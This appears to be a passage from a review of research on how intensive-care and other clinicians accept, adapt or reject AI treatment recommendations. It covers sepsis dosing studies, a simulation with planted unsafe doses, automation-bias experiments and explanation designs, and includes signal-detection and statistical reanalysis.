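Seven clinicians ignored the advice. Nothing they said in 21 decisions suggested that it had affected their choice, and in three they didn't mention it. One attending rejected both parts of a recommendation to give the 39-year-old a vasopressor and 75 ml of fluid over four hours, reasoning that her high blood sugar was making her lose fluid in her urine. Some of this group did become less sure of themselves, though. Another attending said the recommendation had made them think more about vasopressors than usual, but kept to the original plan.

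Twelve clinicians negotiated, that is, they weighed the parts of a recommendation separately. The advice did not influence half of their 36 decisions, and they accepted at least one part of it in many of the others. One agreed to start a vasopressor, looked at the chart again, noticed that the patient had received no fluid, and decided to give a little fluid too.

Three clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. They followed the recommendation in three of nine decisions, mainly when they were unsure. One attending was undecided about a woman whose blood pressure was slightly low but whose heart rate was improving, and deferred to the system. For another patient, the same attending rejected without hesitation a recommended noradrenaline dose of 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

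Two clinicians relied on the advice, accepting at least part of it every time. One of them, an attending with more than ten years in intensive care, felt obliged to choose the treatment with the highest score. The system's Q-values are often nearly tied, so a higher score may mean very little.

Only three clinicians accepted or rejected the whole recommendation, as most research on AI advice assumes people do. On average, the negotiators rated the usefulness of the system's recommendations 4.6 out of 7, while the other clinicians rated it 2.8.

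### Which drug, how much and when

In 14 of their 36 decisions, the negotiators agreed with the advice on one treatment but not the other. Such a combination has its own Q-value, which may be lower than that of either plan.

Doctors discussed the size of the dose in 12 decisions and usually rejected it. But some were glad to have the figure when it fell within the range they expected. One attending said that if the system's recommendation matched the general plan, its figure for the amount of fluid would leave one less decision to make.

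Other clinicians accepted a treatment but changed its timing. An attending who did not object to a small dose of noradrenaline wanted to give fluid first and add the drug if the patient hadn't responded within a couple of hours. Another postponed the fluid because the system had recommended a vasopressor.

The doctors accepted surprising advice more readily for patients who seemed stable than for those who seemed to be getting worse. One fellow would have tried fluid first but was comfortable with the recommended vasopressor because the choice was "a coin toss anyway". If other doctors behave the same way, advice will influence them most when they think the choice makes little difference.

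Other doctors' choices also influenced decisions. One attending wanted to put a patient back on a vasopressor, saw on the chart that very few doctors had done so in similar cases, and chose fluid instead. Peers' doses had no significant influence in the 86-doctor experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, possibly because a plot of many doses is less persuasive than a chart that makes a doctor's plan look rare.

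### Types of doctor, or types of decision?

Each clinician made only three decisions with advice, which is too few to show that the four groups are four kinds of doctor. By the researchers' coding, the advice influenced 27 of the 72 decisions, or 37.5%. Suppose all 24 clinicians were identical and each had a 37.5% chance of being influenced in any one decision. The chance of ignoring all three recommendations would be 0.625³, or 24%, and the chance of accepting some part of all three would be 0.375³, or 5%. We would then expect about six clinicians to ignore the advice every time and about one to rely on it every time, and the study found seven and two.

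Seniority didn't predict the pattern either. Five of the seven doctors who ignored the advice were attendings, and so were both of those who relied on it.

A radiotherapy study with more decisions per doctor gives better evidence that some doctors consistently refuse advice. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025), cancer doctors chose a dose for the rest of each patient's treatment, saw the dose recommended by a real reinforcement-learning system along with predictions of tumour control and side effects, and then chose again. They changed 57% of 72 lung cancer decisions and 47% of 72 liver cancer decisions.

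In the lung study, nine doctors judged eight patients each. One changed every dose and two changed none. If every doctor had a 57% chance of changing any given dose, a particular doctor would change none of the eight only about once in 800 times, so chance is a poor explanation for the two who made no changes.

Yet one of those two later changed two doses for liver cancer. This doctor had remarked that several large trials had found no benefit from higher doses in lung cancer, so the refusal was about that treatment and not about AI in general. The other gave every recommendation the highest possible trust score and followed none of them any further than before. (No group chose twice without advice, so some of the changes may have come from simply thinking again.)

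The time of day and the presence of colleagues might also matter. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, set out to test this with doctors and nurses at three London hospitals, using the AI Clinician's advice for one patient. Their design can't answer the question because they interviewed eight people (nine according to the abstract), reported no acceptance rates, and asked junior doctors to imagine a ward round but senior doctors a night shift, so the effects of seniority and time of day can't be separated. One first-year doctor said that at night they would follow the advice only if it was sensible and agreed with their own view, and would rather ask a colleague.

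The interviews are more informative about nurses, who adjust vasopressors within limits that doctors set. Like doctors, they accepted some parts of a recommendation and questioned or refused others. A junior nurse partly agreed with the vasopressor dose but refused the extra fluid because the patient was passing little urine. A senior nurse was willing to start treatment on the system's advice, but couldn't see why it continued a low dose of vasopressor once the blood pressure had reached its target. If a hospital prepared only its doctors for such a system, it would leave out some of the people who act on the recommendations.

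### Why clinicians refused

Some of the refusals in the 2023 think-aloud study came from flaws in the system, some from the clinicians' habits, and some from information missing from the records.

**Departures from guidelines.** Eight clinicians expected the system to follow the guidelines, which at the time called for about 30 ml of fluid per kilogram and then vasopressors if the blood pressure stayed low. One said they never go straight to vasopressors. This looks mostly like habit, because the guidelines allow for exceptions and the best order is uncertain. The 2026 guideline still leaves room for disagreement about the order. NEJM Clinician lists fluids before vasopressors among its recommendations, while ICU Management & Practice (2026) describes it as encouraging earlier vasopressors and fluid doses that depend on repeated assessment.

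Some of these refusals have reasons other than habit. One attending stopped trusting the system when it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure wasn't low. The model may have done this because its design can group patients with rather different blood pressures into the same state and give them the same advice.

Five clinicians, most of them experienced, judged the advice against their own practice. They assumed that the system reflected what average doctors do and that they were better than average. The first assumption is wrong, because the AI Clinician ranks treatments by the outcomes that followed them, not by how often doctors chose them. Two clinicians thought the system sometimes recommended too much fluid, while another thought it recommended absurdly little. They were not always looking at the same patient, but personal habit probably explains part of the difference.

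Some recommended doses can look absurd to doctors. The third of the system's five fluid levels was 75 ml over four hours, which one attending compared to "sprinkling water on her". The guideline's first 30 ml per kilogram would give a 70 kg adult 2,100 ml, 28 times as much. The fault here is in the model's design. Its dose levels were based on what doctors gave in the records, and they came out low because patients receive little fluid in most four-hour blocks. Doctors who order fluid by the half-litre will find few of these levels usable.

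The clinicians thought four hours a reasonable interval for stable patients, but four of them were uncomfortable committing to a riskier treatment for that long. They would normally give some fluid and look for an effect after an hour or two. The four-hour interval is also a design fault that many later systems share. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 papers on sepsis, ten of which used only four-hour steps.

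Sun and Tang trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. The one-hour and two-hour policies did best overall with one of the two training methods, but the margins were small. On records divided into four-hour blocks, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9, and the doctors' own treatment scored 94.1, on a scale where 100 would mean every patient survived. These scores come from off-policy evaluation, so they don't show that any of the policies would save lives. But they suggest that developers could shorten the step to suit doctors without an obvious loss.

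However, shorter steps make the evaluation's estimate less reliable. Each past patient's weight becomes a product of more fractions, which concentrates the weight on fewer patients.

Eleven clinicians said they would examine the patient before deciding. Some would raise the patient's legs, which sends blood back to the heart and shows whether more fluid is likely to help. Others would use ultrasound or look at how ill the patient seemed. One attending said that a doctor at the bedside could collect one or two pieces of data better than any the system had. This objection is fair, and neither a new algorithm nor a more open-minded doctor would supply the missing information. Its absence also affects what the system learns. If doctors in the records it learns from chose treatments partly from what they saw at the bedside, the system may attribute an outcome to a treatment when it was due to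 how ill the patient was.

Several clinicians were cautious for the more general reason that nobody had shown that the system improves outcomes. Some wanted a randomised trial. One attending would have been convinced by a system that matched their own decisions 95% of the time. Such a system would save work but could hardly improve on that attending's treatment.

### What each piece of information does

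A recommendation usually arrives with other information, such as a risk score or a chart of what other doctors did, and any of it might change a decision. To separate these influences, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treated a display as a collection of "reasoning cues", each a single piece of information that could affect a doctor's thinking. The study's model, which was not trained by reinforcement learning, drew every cue from the 100 past patients most similar to the current one.

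The researchers first joined six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds, without any AI, to see how the teams made decisions. Doctors often handled uncertainty by giving a small treatment and watching what happened. As one put it, "response to treatment is diagnostic information".

That remark explains much of the negotiation over timing in the earlier study. It also shows a limitation of the AI Clinician, which assumes that a patient's recorded state contains everything relevant. Under that assumption, a dose is valuable only for its effect on the patient, not for what the doctor learns from it, so the system has no basis for recommending a test dose.

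In the second part, 25 fellows thought aloud about four complex patients. They saw an AI display for three of the patients and no display for the other. The seven displays used different combinations of the eight cues.

| Cue | What the fellows saw | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical features | Measurements that the patient shared with similar patients | Nothing that the researchers could detect |
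| Unusual features | Measurements that set the patient apart | Went back to the chart to resolve conflicting signs |
| Risk score | How many similar patients died, or later received a vasopressor | Planned a small test treatment if the risk was moderate; felt surer of their plan if a high or low risk fitted it |
| Risk by plan | Whether that risk differed between treatments | Leaned towards the lower-risk plan; if there was no difference, kept to their usual practice |
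| Peer frequency | How often doctors gave a treatment to similar patients | Felt reassured if it was common and had second thoughts if it was rare |
| Peer consensus | Whether more than 60% of similar patients got the same treatment | Used a consensus to choose between two plans; took its absence to mean that several were acceptable |
| Mention of a plan | A treatment named on the screen | Considered it |
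| Recommended plan | A treatment presented as the best | Accepted it if it fitted their own view; otherwise adapted it, rejected it or looked for a reason behind it |

Mentioning a treatment may have made doctors much more likely to consider it. One patient, a man in his 70s, had probably received too much fluid. Every display for him mentioned diuretics, drugs that make the body pass more urine. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics, compared with one of the six who saw none. With so few fellows, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time even if the mention made no difference, so the result is only suggestive. Nine of the 12 went on to give diuretics, though they disagreed about whether the AI had influenced them.

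That disagreement matters for the 2023 study too. Its researchers classed clinicians as ignoring the advice when nothing they said indicated an influence. But people don't always notice where their ideas come from, so some of the seven may have been influenced without knowing it.

A cue can also move a decision in the opposite direction from the one it suggests. For one woman, the display of unusual features flagged a history of heart-valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluid. Four of the five fellows who saw it looked further, decided that the problem had resolved, and became more willing to give fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre. If agreement were the only measure, this would count as a rejection of the AI, even though the cue prompted a closer look at her heart.

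Fellows seldom accepted a recommendation that conflicted with their first assessment. All six who saw a direct recommendation to take a man in his 70s off his second vasopressor agreed with it, but most fellows who saw other displays, or none, were considering a similar plan. When a recommendation seemed too aggressive, fellows often adapted it. Several who were advised to add a second vasopressor for a woman with a history of valve problems preferred to give fluid first and add the drug only if she didn't respond.

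Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) connect this behaviour with the negotiation in their earlier study. Their new analysis tracks individual thoughts instead of sorting clinicians into groups. That seems the better approach, since the arithmetic above gave little reason to think clinicians fall into four fixed types.

In both parts of the study, doctors expected AI to confirm the guidelines for routine steps, such as starting treatment when sepsis is first suspected. They were more open to new information where practice varies and guidelines don't cover the decision, above all on how much fluid to give. But clinicians found the AI Clinician's fluid doses the hardest part of its advice to take seriously.

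## Do doctors stop unsafe recommendations?

A clinician who refuses all advice that conflicts with their own plan will avoid some bad advice without recognising it as bad. To test whether doctors recognise dangerous doses, Festor and colleagues showed 38 doctors in a simulated intensive care ward a mixture of safe and dangerous recommendations, all made up by the researchers. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous doses and 29% of the safe ones.

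### Six patients on a simulated ward

Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, one after another, as on a ward round. The room held a mannequin that the doctor could examine, a monitor showing vital signs, a paper chart of observations and blood results, and a handover note with the patient's history. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers to questions.

After assessing the patient, the doctor chose a dose of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline for the next hour. The doctor also rated their confidence from 1 to 10 and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves). Then the supposed AI's doses appeared on a large screen. The doctor said how much they agreed with these doses and answered the questions about dose, confidence and help again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the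 recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

The researchers added this last question because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it is dangerous. They explained the difference to every participant before the session.

Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. The order varied, except that the first was always safe so that the doctor would begin with some trust in the system. Each unsafe recommendation was an extreme underdose or overdose of one or both drugs. One example was a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. Vasopressors tighten blood vessels, which would make this patient's heart pump against more resistance and push more blood back through the leak.

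An independent panel of intensive-care specialists checked the cases. Some of the study's researchers had worked on dangerous doses before. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment for the AI Clinician, the real reinforcement-learning system.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping the dose. With most doctors, the nurse was arguing for a dangerous treatment.

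### What the 92% counts

| | After a safe recommendation (152 decisions) | After an unsafe recommendation (76 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the dose | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid (ml/h) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The doctors would have stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe doses and 44 of the 152 safe ones. This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

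In their abstract, however, Festor and colleagues write that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations and 29% rejected safe ones. The 92% is a share of decisions, not of clinicians. It also includes about seven decisions in which the doctor would not have stopped the unsafe dose but wanted a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues counted these as rejections because they assumed the senior doctor would most likely have rejected the dose.

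The 92% includes requests for help and the 29% doesn't, so the two numbers aren't comparable. Doctors wanted help after 36% of safe recommendations. They probably also stopped some of these, but the overlap could be anything from none to complete. If requests for help are included, the figure for safe recommendations is therefore between 36% and 65%, which makes the doctors look less discerning than a comparison of 92% with 29% does.

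A request for help also doesn't show that the doctor had noticed something wrong. Doctors wanted help in 40% of cases before they had seen any recommendation. This rose to 57% after unsafe advice, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.016), so dangerous doses did prompt some extra requests. But doctors wanted help with about seven of the 13 or so unsafe doses they would have let through (54%), compared with about 57% of those they stopped. The comparison is rough because there were so few cases, but it provides no evidence that doctors who missed a dangerous dose were especially uneasy about it.

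The assumption about senior doctors matters less than whether a senior colleague is there to ask. If the senior colleague stopped unsafe doses at the same rate as the senior doctors in the experiment, they would catch about six of the seven referred doses, and the total would be 91% instead of 92%.

### Juniors, seniors and the nurse

Doctors with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% of unsafe doses, and more experienced doctors stopped 83%. (Together these figures give about 82%, not the overall 83%, but a single decision could explain the difference.) Festor and colleagues call the gap between the two groups a non-significant trend, with a p-value of 0.11. Even "trend" seems too strong, because a standard comparison of 79% and 83% in groups of this size gives a p-value of about 0.66. The study provides almost no evidence that senior doctors are better at stopping unsafe doses,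 though it was too small to rule that out.

Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than seniors did, in 70% of cases compared with 28%. With those requests counted, juniors stopped or referred 94% of unsafe doses and seniors 91%. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors should perhaps use some systems only if they can reach a senior.

It was hard to predict which doctors would miss an unsafe dose. Those who missed the most tended to have chosen unusual doses themselves at the start, but the correlation was not significant. About a fifth of the doctors had experience of AI research, but this made no difference.

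The nurse challenged the doctor's decision in 38 cases, and in 36 of them the doctor kept to it. The other two doctors, both junior, had meant to stop an unsafe dose, but the nurse persuaded them to accept it.

Two out of 38 is 5%, but the true rate could be anything from about 1% to 18%. (Festor and colleagues give a 95% interval for the share who held firm that runs up to 103%, because the simple formula they used can go above 100% when a proportion is close to it.) The rate was higher among juniors. There were about 17 of them, and three or four had probably not meant to stop the dose anyway, so the nurse persuaded roughly one in seven of the rest. The nurse was also a researcher reading from a script, so the doctors had no reason to defer to them. A junior doctor on a real night shift may have more reason to defer to a nurse who has run noradrenaline pumps for 20 years.

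### Refusing a dose and still moving towards it

A doctor can stop a recommended dose from being given and still be influenced by it. Doctors changed at least one of their own doses in 105 of the 228 cases after seeing the advice. For vasopressors, the average change was 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, which is a substantial dose, and 0.01 after safe advice. Among the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data, Nagendran and colleagues (2024) found that a doctor's first vasopressor dose differed from the group's average by 0.04. The average change after unsafe advice was about twice that difference.

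The weight of advice, however, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

Doctors can give safe and unsafe advice similar weight and still change their doses much more after unsafe advice, because an extreme dose is further from the one they started with. This could explain why the vasopressor change was eight times as large for unsafe advice. In the eye-tracking group, doctors' final vasopressor doses were on average 0.30 away from unsafe advice and 0.04 away from safe advice. If the average changes were towards the advice, doctors started about 0.38 from the unsafe dose and moved 0.08 closer (21% of the distance), and they started about 0.05 from the safe dose and moved 0.01 closer (20%). The same calculation for fluid gives 21% for unsafe advice and 32% for safe advice. These figures are rough because they combine averages from 38 doctors with averages from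 19 of them, and the close match for vasopressors is partly luck.

For example, suppose the doctor treating the woman with pneumonia plans to give noradrenaline at 0.10, and the system recommends 0.50. She would certainly stop a machine from giving that dose, but the recommendation makes her wonder whether she has underestimated how ill the patient is, so she sets the pump to 0.18. In the experiment, she would count as having stopped an unsafe recommendation, although her patient gets 80% more noradrenaline than she had planned.

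Whether such a change harms anyone depends on the patient. As in the radiotherapy study, clinicians may also have made some of the changes because they had second thoughts unrelated to the AI.

In the second of the six cases, unsafe advice clearly shifted the group's vasopressor doses. The shift was no longer apparent when Festor and colleagues excluded the doctors who had asked for a second opinion. This is reassuring because it means the doctors swayed by the unsafe advice were mostly those who wanted someone to check their decision.

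### How well did they tell safe from unsafe?

A doctor who stopped every recommendation would catch 100% of the unsafe ones, so the 83% means little without the 29%. Signal detection theory, a psychological theory of how people tell signals from noise, combines the two in one number. It assumes that how dangerous a dose seems to the doctor varies from case to case, following one bell curve for safe doses and another for unsafe ones. Unsafe doses seem more dangerous on average, but the curves overlap. The doctor stops any dose that seems more dangerous than a personal threshold.

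The discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. To calculate it, one converts each stopping rate into a position on the standard bell curve and subtracts:

$$d'=z(0.83)-z(0.29)=0.95-(-0.55)\approx 1.5$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on the curve with a proportion $p$ of the area below it. A d′ of zero would mean that doctors couldn't tell safe doses from unsafe ones. At a d′ of 1.5, a randomly chosen unsafe recommendation will seem more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

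With this many decisions, the true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.9. The estimate also pools doctors who probably had different thresholds, and this pooling tends to make d′ look smaller than it is for each doctor.

A d′ of 1.5 is good but leaves a lot of overlap between doctors' responses to safe and unsafe recommendations, especially for errors this crude. One reason is that the doctors disagreed so much about the normal dose. In the eye-tracking group, a doctor's first fluid dose differed from the group's average by 217 ml an hour. An ordinary recommendation could therefore be several hundred millilitres from what a particular doctor would give, and some doctors will have judged it dangerous.

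### When only one dose in a hundred is unsafe

In the experiment, one recommendation in three was unsafe, which is too many for any hospital to accept. If a hospital's system made 1,000 recommendations, ten of them unsafe, and doctors stopped safe and unsafe doses each at the same rate as in the experiment, they would stop about eight of the ten unsafe doses and 287 (29%) of the 990 safe ones.

Review by doctors is worthwhile because it lowers the share of unsafe doses from one in 100 to about one in 400 among the 705 or so they let through. But only about one in 36 of the 295 doses they stop is unsafe. A hospital that treated every refusal as a sign of a fault in the system would therefore mostly be investigating differences of opinion.

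Doctors could refuse less often, but only by missing more. The table keeps d′ at 1.5 and moves the threshold.

| Doctors' threshold | Unsafe doses stopped | Safe doses stopped | Unsafe doses missed, out of 10 | Safe doses stopped, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment | 83% | 29% | 2 | 287 |
| Slower to stop a dose | 59% | 10% | 4 | 99 |
| Quicker to stop a dose | 95% | 55% | Fewer than 1 | About 550 |

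When a doctor stops a safe dose, the patient gets the dose the doctor would have given without the system. The 287 unnecessary refusals therefore matter only if the system's doses are better than the doctor's, in which case the hospital loses more than a quarter of the benefit it hoped for.

The threshold would probably change on a real ward. A doctor who has seen 200 acceptable recommendations in a row has good reason to check the next one less closely, especially when busy. Results would then move towards the second row of the table, where doctors miss four of the ten unsafe doses. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because two of the five recommendations after the opening safe case were unsafe, which gave the doctors good reason to stay alert.

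### An easy test in several ways

The errors had to be extreme because the right dose is unknown. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using only extreme errors may overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice in general. A vasopressor dose twice what the patient needs might do real harm without looking strange. Extreme doses are also the easiest errors for software to block with a simple rule, so the errors that reached doctors on a ward would tend to be less obvious.

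The design also made "unusual" and "unsafe" nearly the same thing. A reinforcement-learning system is only useful if it sometimes recommends something doctors wouldn't have done. The doctor then has to tell surprising advice that is better than usual practice from surprising advice that is harmful, often without being given a reason, which Festor and colleagues call a "mysterious oracle dilemma." In their experiment, a doctor could have scored very well by stopping every surprising dose, but on a ward this would mean rejecting any advice that improved on usual practice.

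The doctors also weren't rushed. They had about seven minutes per patient, and those in the eye-tracking group took 5.4 on average. More importantly, the researchers asked them whether they would stop each dose, which no one does on a ward. The experiment therefore measured whether doctors could recognise a dangerous dose when prompted, which is easier than noticing one unprompted at the end of a long shift. Their answers also had no consequences, because no pump was running and no patient was waiting.

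Other differences between the simulation and real practice could make unsafe recommendations less harmful in a hospital. Intensive-care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, rather than an exact hourly dose. The nurse adjusts the drug to reach that target, so a dangerous dose might be corrected within minutes. Doctors can also change the treatment after seeing how the patient responds, whereas the simulation included only one decision per patient. But a hospital that let a system set doses automatically would lose part of that protection.

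### Automation bias in other clinical tasks

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. In medicine, most of the evidence comes from diagnosis and is much less reassuring than the 83% figure.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. The stated source made no difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower if they thought an AI had produced it, but followed it just as much.

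Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, as did 42% of the other physicians. Gaube and colleagues call these people susceptible, but two X-rays may be too few to support that label. Radiologists misdiagnosed about half of the cases with wrong advice. If each radiologist had an even chance of misdiagnosing each case, a quarter would misdiagnose both, which is close to the observed 28%. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice goes with wrong diagnoses, but weaker evidence for a distinct group of susceptible doctors.

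A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the same 2026 review, found larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

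The most recent randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026), concerns language models. In it, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in how such models work and how to check their output. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases, but only for half of the physicians.

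Akhtar and colleagues (2025), who registered the trial as *Trust or Verify?*, planned to give physicians points for the final diagnosis, for listing plausible alternatives, for naming evidence for and against each one, and for proposing sensible next steps. Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

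That average understates the effect because three of the six cases had no planted errors. On the leading diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%. If they did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 29 percentage points. The physicians had been trained to expect errors, had more than 12 minutes per case, and didn't have to look at the advice.

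Consulting a language model or reading an X-ray is very different from setting a vasopressor dose. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested a more similar task, because its participants decided whether to treat. In the first of two online experiments, 105 physicians saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

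The physicians learned after each patient whether that patient had recovered. They still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated it more effective in the first group (69.5 against 51 on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both). In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effect at 68 and 47, when the right answer was zero for both.

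Part of the reason may be that doctors who follow the advice see little of the evidence against it. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and so saw only three who went without the drug, too few to judge how many would have recovered anyway. With the "barely sensitive" patients, a typical physician treated about 17 and left about 13 untreated. This was a much fairer comparison, and the physicians' average estimate of the drug's effect for these patients was almost exactly right. Sepsis doctors who usually followed a system's advice would have the same difficulty discovering that it was wrong, and they would also have to wait weeks for the outcome.

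The physicians in these experiments knew nothing about the disease except what they saw on the screen, so relying on the label was not unreasonable at first. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this and think the physicians might have paid more attention to the outcomes if someone had told them that the system was experimental, as Festor and colleagues more or less did.

The X-ray, mammogram and language-model experiments compared doctors' decisions after wrong advice with their decisions after right advice, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. Like concordance figures, these results don't show how often doctors would have made the same decisions without advice.

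*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors' diagnoses matched an AI assistant's mistakes. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The assistant ran in every consultation, but its suggestions were shown on the screen in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' leading diagnosis matched its mistake 56% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 39% of the time if they couldn't. Most of the matches would therefore have happened anyway, because the same cases were hard for both. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Overall, doctors were more likely to include the right diagnosis in their list with the assistant (75%) than without it (62%). The authors' affiliations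 include the assistant's maker, which is a reason for some caution about this benefit.

Studies differ on how heavily clinicians rely on AI recommendations. In the 2026 pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classifying skin images relied mostly on their own judgment.

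### Why the intensive-care doctors seemed to do better

Some of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. The diagnostic experiments scored the doctor's final answer, while the 83% comes from a question about whether to stop a machine. The simulation's closest equivalent to a final answer is the final prescription, which the unsafe advice did affect. Switching to a wrong diagnosis is always an error, but a doctor who moves a fifth of the way towards a wrong dose may still prescribe a tolerable one.

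The errors also differed in how visible they were. A fivefold overdose of noradrenaline is obvious to anyone who prescribes the drug every day. The planted errors in the language-model trial were "subtle yet clinically significant", according to its registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, no single recommendation looked wrong, and only the pattern of recoveries could expose the labels.

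Familiarity with the task probably helped too, since the doctors in the simulation were working in their own specialty, on a decision they make many times a week. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, includes 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice. In these studies, wrong advice often lowered performance, but experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it.

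The share of wrong advice is a less likely explanation, because doctors in all four studies had plenty of chances to become suspicious. The advice was wrong a quarter of the time in the X-ray experiment, 30% of the time in the later part of the mammogram study, a third of the time in the simulation and half the time in the flawed arm of the language-model trial.

When the doctor sees the recommendation may matter more. In the simulation, every doctor examined the patient and committed to a dose before the recommendation appeared. Gaube and colleagues showed the advice together with the X-ray. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. A doctor who has already written down 0.10 can compare it with a recommended 0.50. But a system like the AI Clinician,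 which recalculates its advice every four hours, will often display a dose before the doctor examines the patient.

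## Do explanations help doctors tell good advice from bad?

Every recommended dose in the London simulation, safe or unsafe, came with four explanations. Clinicians, researchers and regulators have asked for explanations of AI advice, partly because they hope explanations will help doctors catch mistakes. As Nagendran and colleagues (2024) describe it, a doctor would see a dangerous dose and the reasons for it, find a flaw in the reasons (or nothing in them that would justify such an odd dose), and reject it. Suppose a system recommends five times the noradrenaline for the woman with pneumonia and cites an arterial pressure of 38. Her doctor sees 58 on the monitor and realises that the record contains a faulty measurement.

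If explanations help doctors tell good advice from bad, doctors who see them should stop more unsafe doses without also stopping more safe ones. In signal detection theory, this would be a rise in d′, which measures how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart. An explanation that makes doctors more trusting or more suspicious of all advice only changes their threshold for stopping a dose. Most experiments on explanations have instead measured outcomes such as how much doses changed or how useful doctors said the explanation was.

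### Four ways to explain a dose

Festor and colleagues made up both the doses and the explanations in the simulation, but they modelled the explanations on types that a reinforcement-learning system could compute.

One was a sentence about the difference in Q-value between the recommended treatment and the alternatives. If $a^*$ is the recommended treatment in state $s$ and $a$ is an alternative, the program subtracts:

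$$\Delta Q = Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a)$$

For the woman with pneumonia, whose two best treatments scored 61 and 58, the sentence would reveal the near-tie by describing the recommended doses as only marginally better. But the sentence is based on the same Q-values as the recommendation. If misleading records have given a dangerous dose a much higher Q-value than the others, the sentence will describe that dose as far better.

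Another explanation gave the predicted change in short-term mortality after a change of dose. With the AI Clinician's patient states, a program could count how many past patients in the woman's state died within a day of each treatment. If 9% died after the recommended treatment and 12% after the runner-up, it would display a fall of three percentage points. Doctors can read that more easily than a Q-value, but misleading records can distort both, because the sickest patients tend to get the most noradrenaline. The AI Clinician's reward also depends on survival at 90 days, not on short-term mortality.

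The screen also listed the three past patients whose records had most influenced the recommendation. To find them, a program can leave out one patient at a time, recalculate the Q-value and measure how much it changes. Suppose only ten past blocks paired the woman's state with the recommended treatment, and one of them ended in death, a reward of minus 100. Leaving out that block would raise the average from 61 to about 79 (ignoring indirect effects in other states). A doctor who learned this would know that the recommendation depends on very few patients. She could also look at those patients' records and judge whether they resembled hers. This is the only one of the four explanations that offers evidence from outside the model's own estimates.

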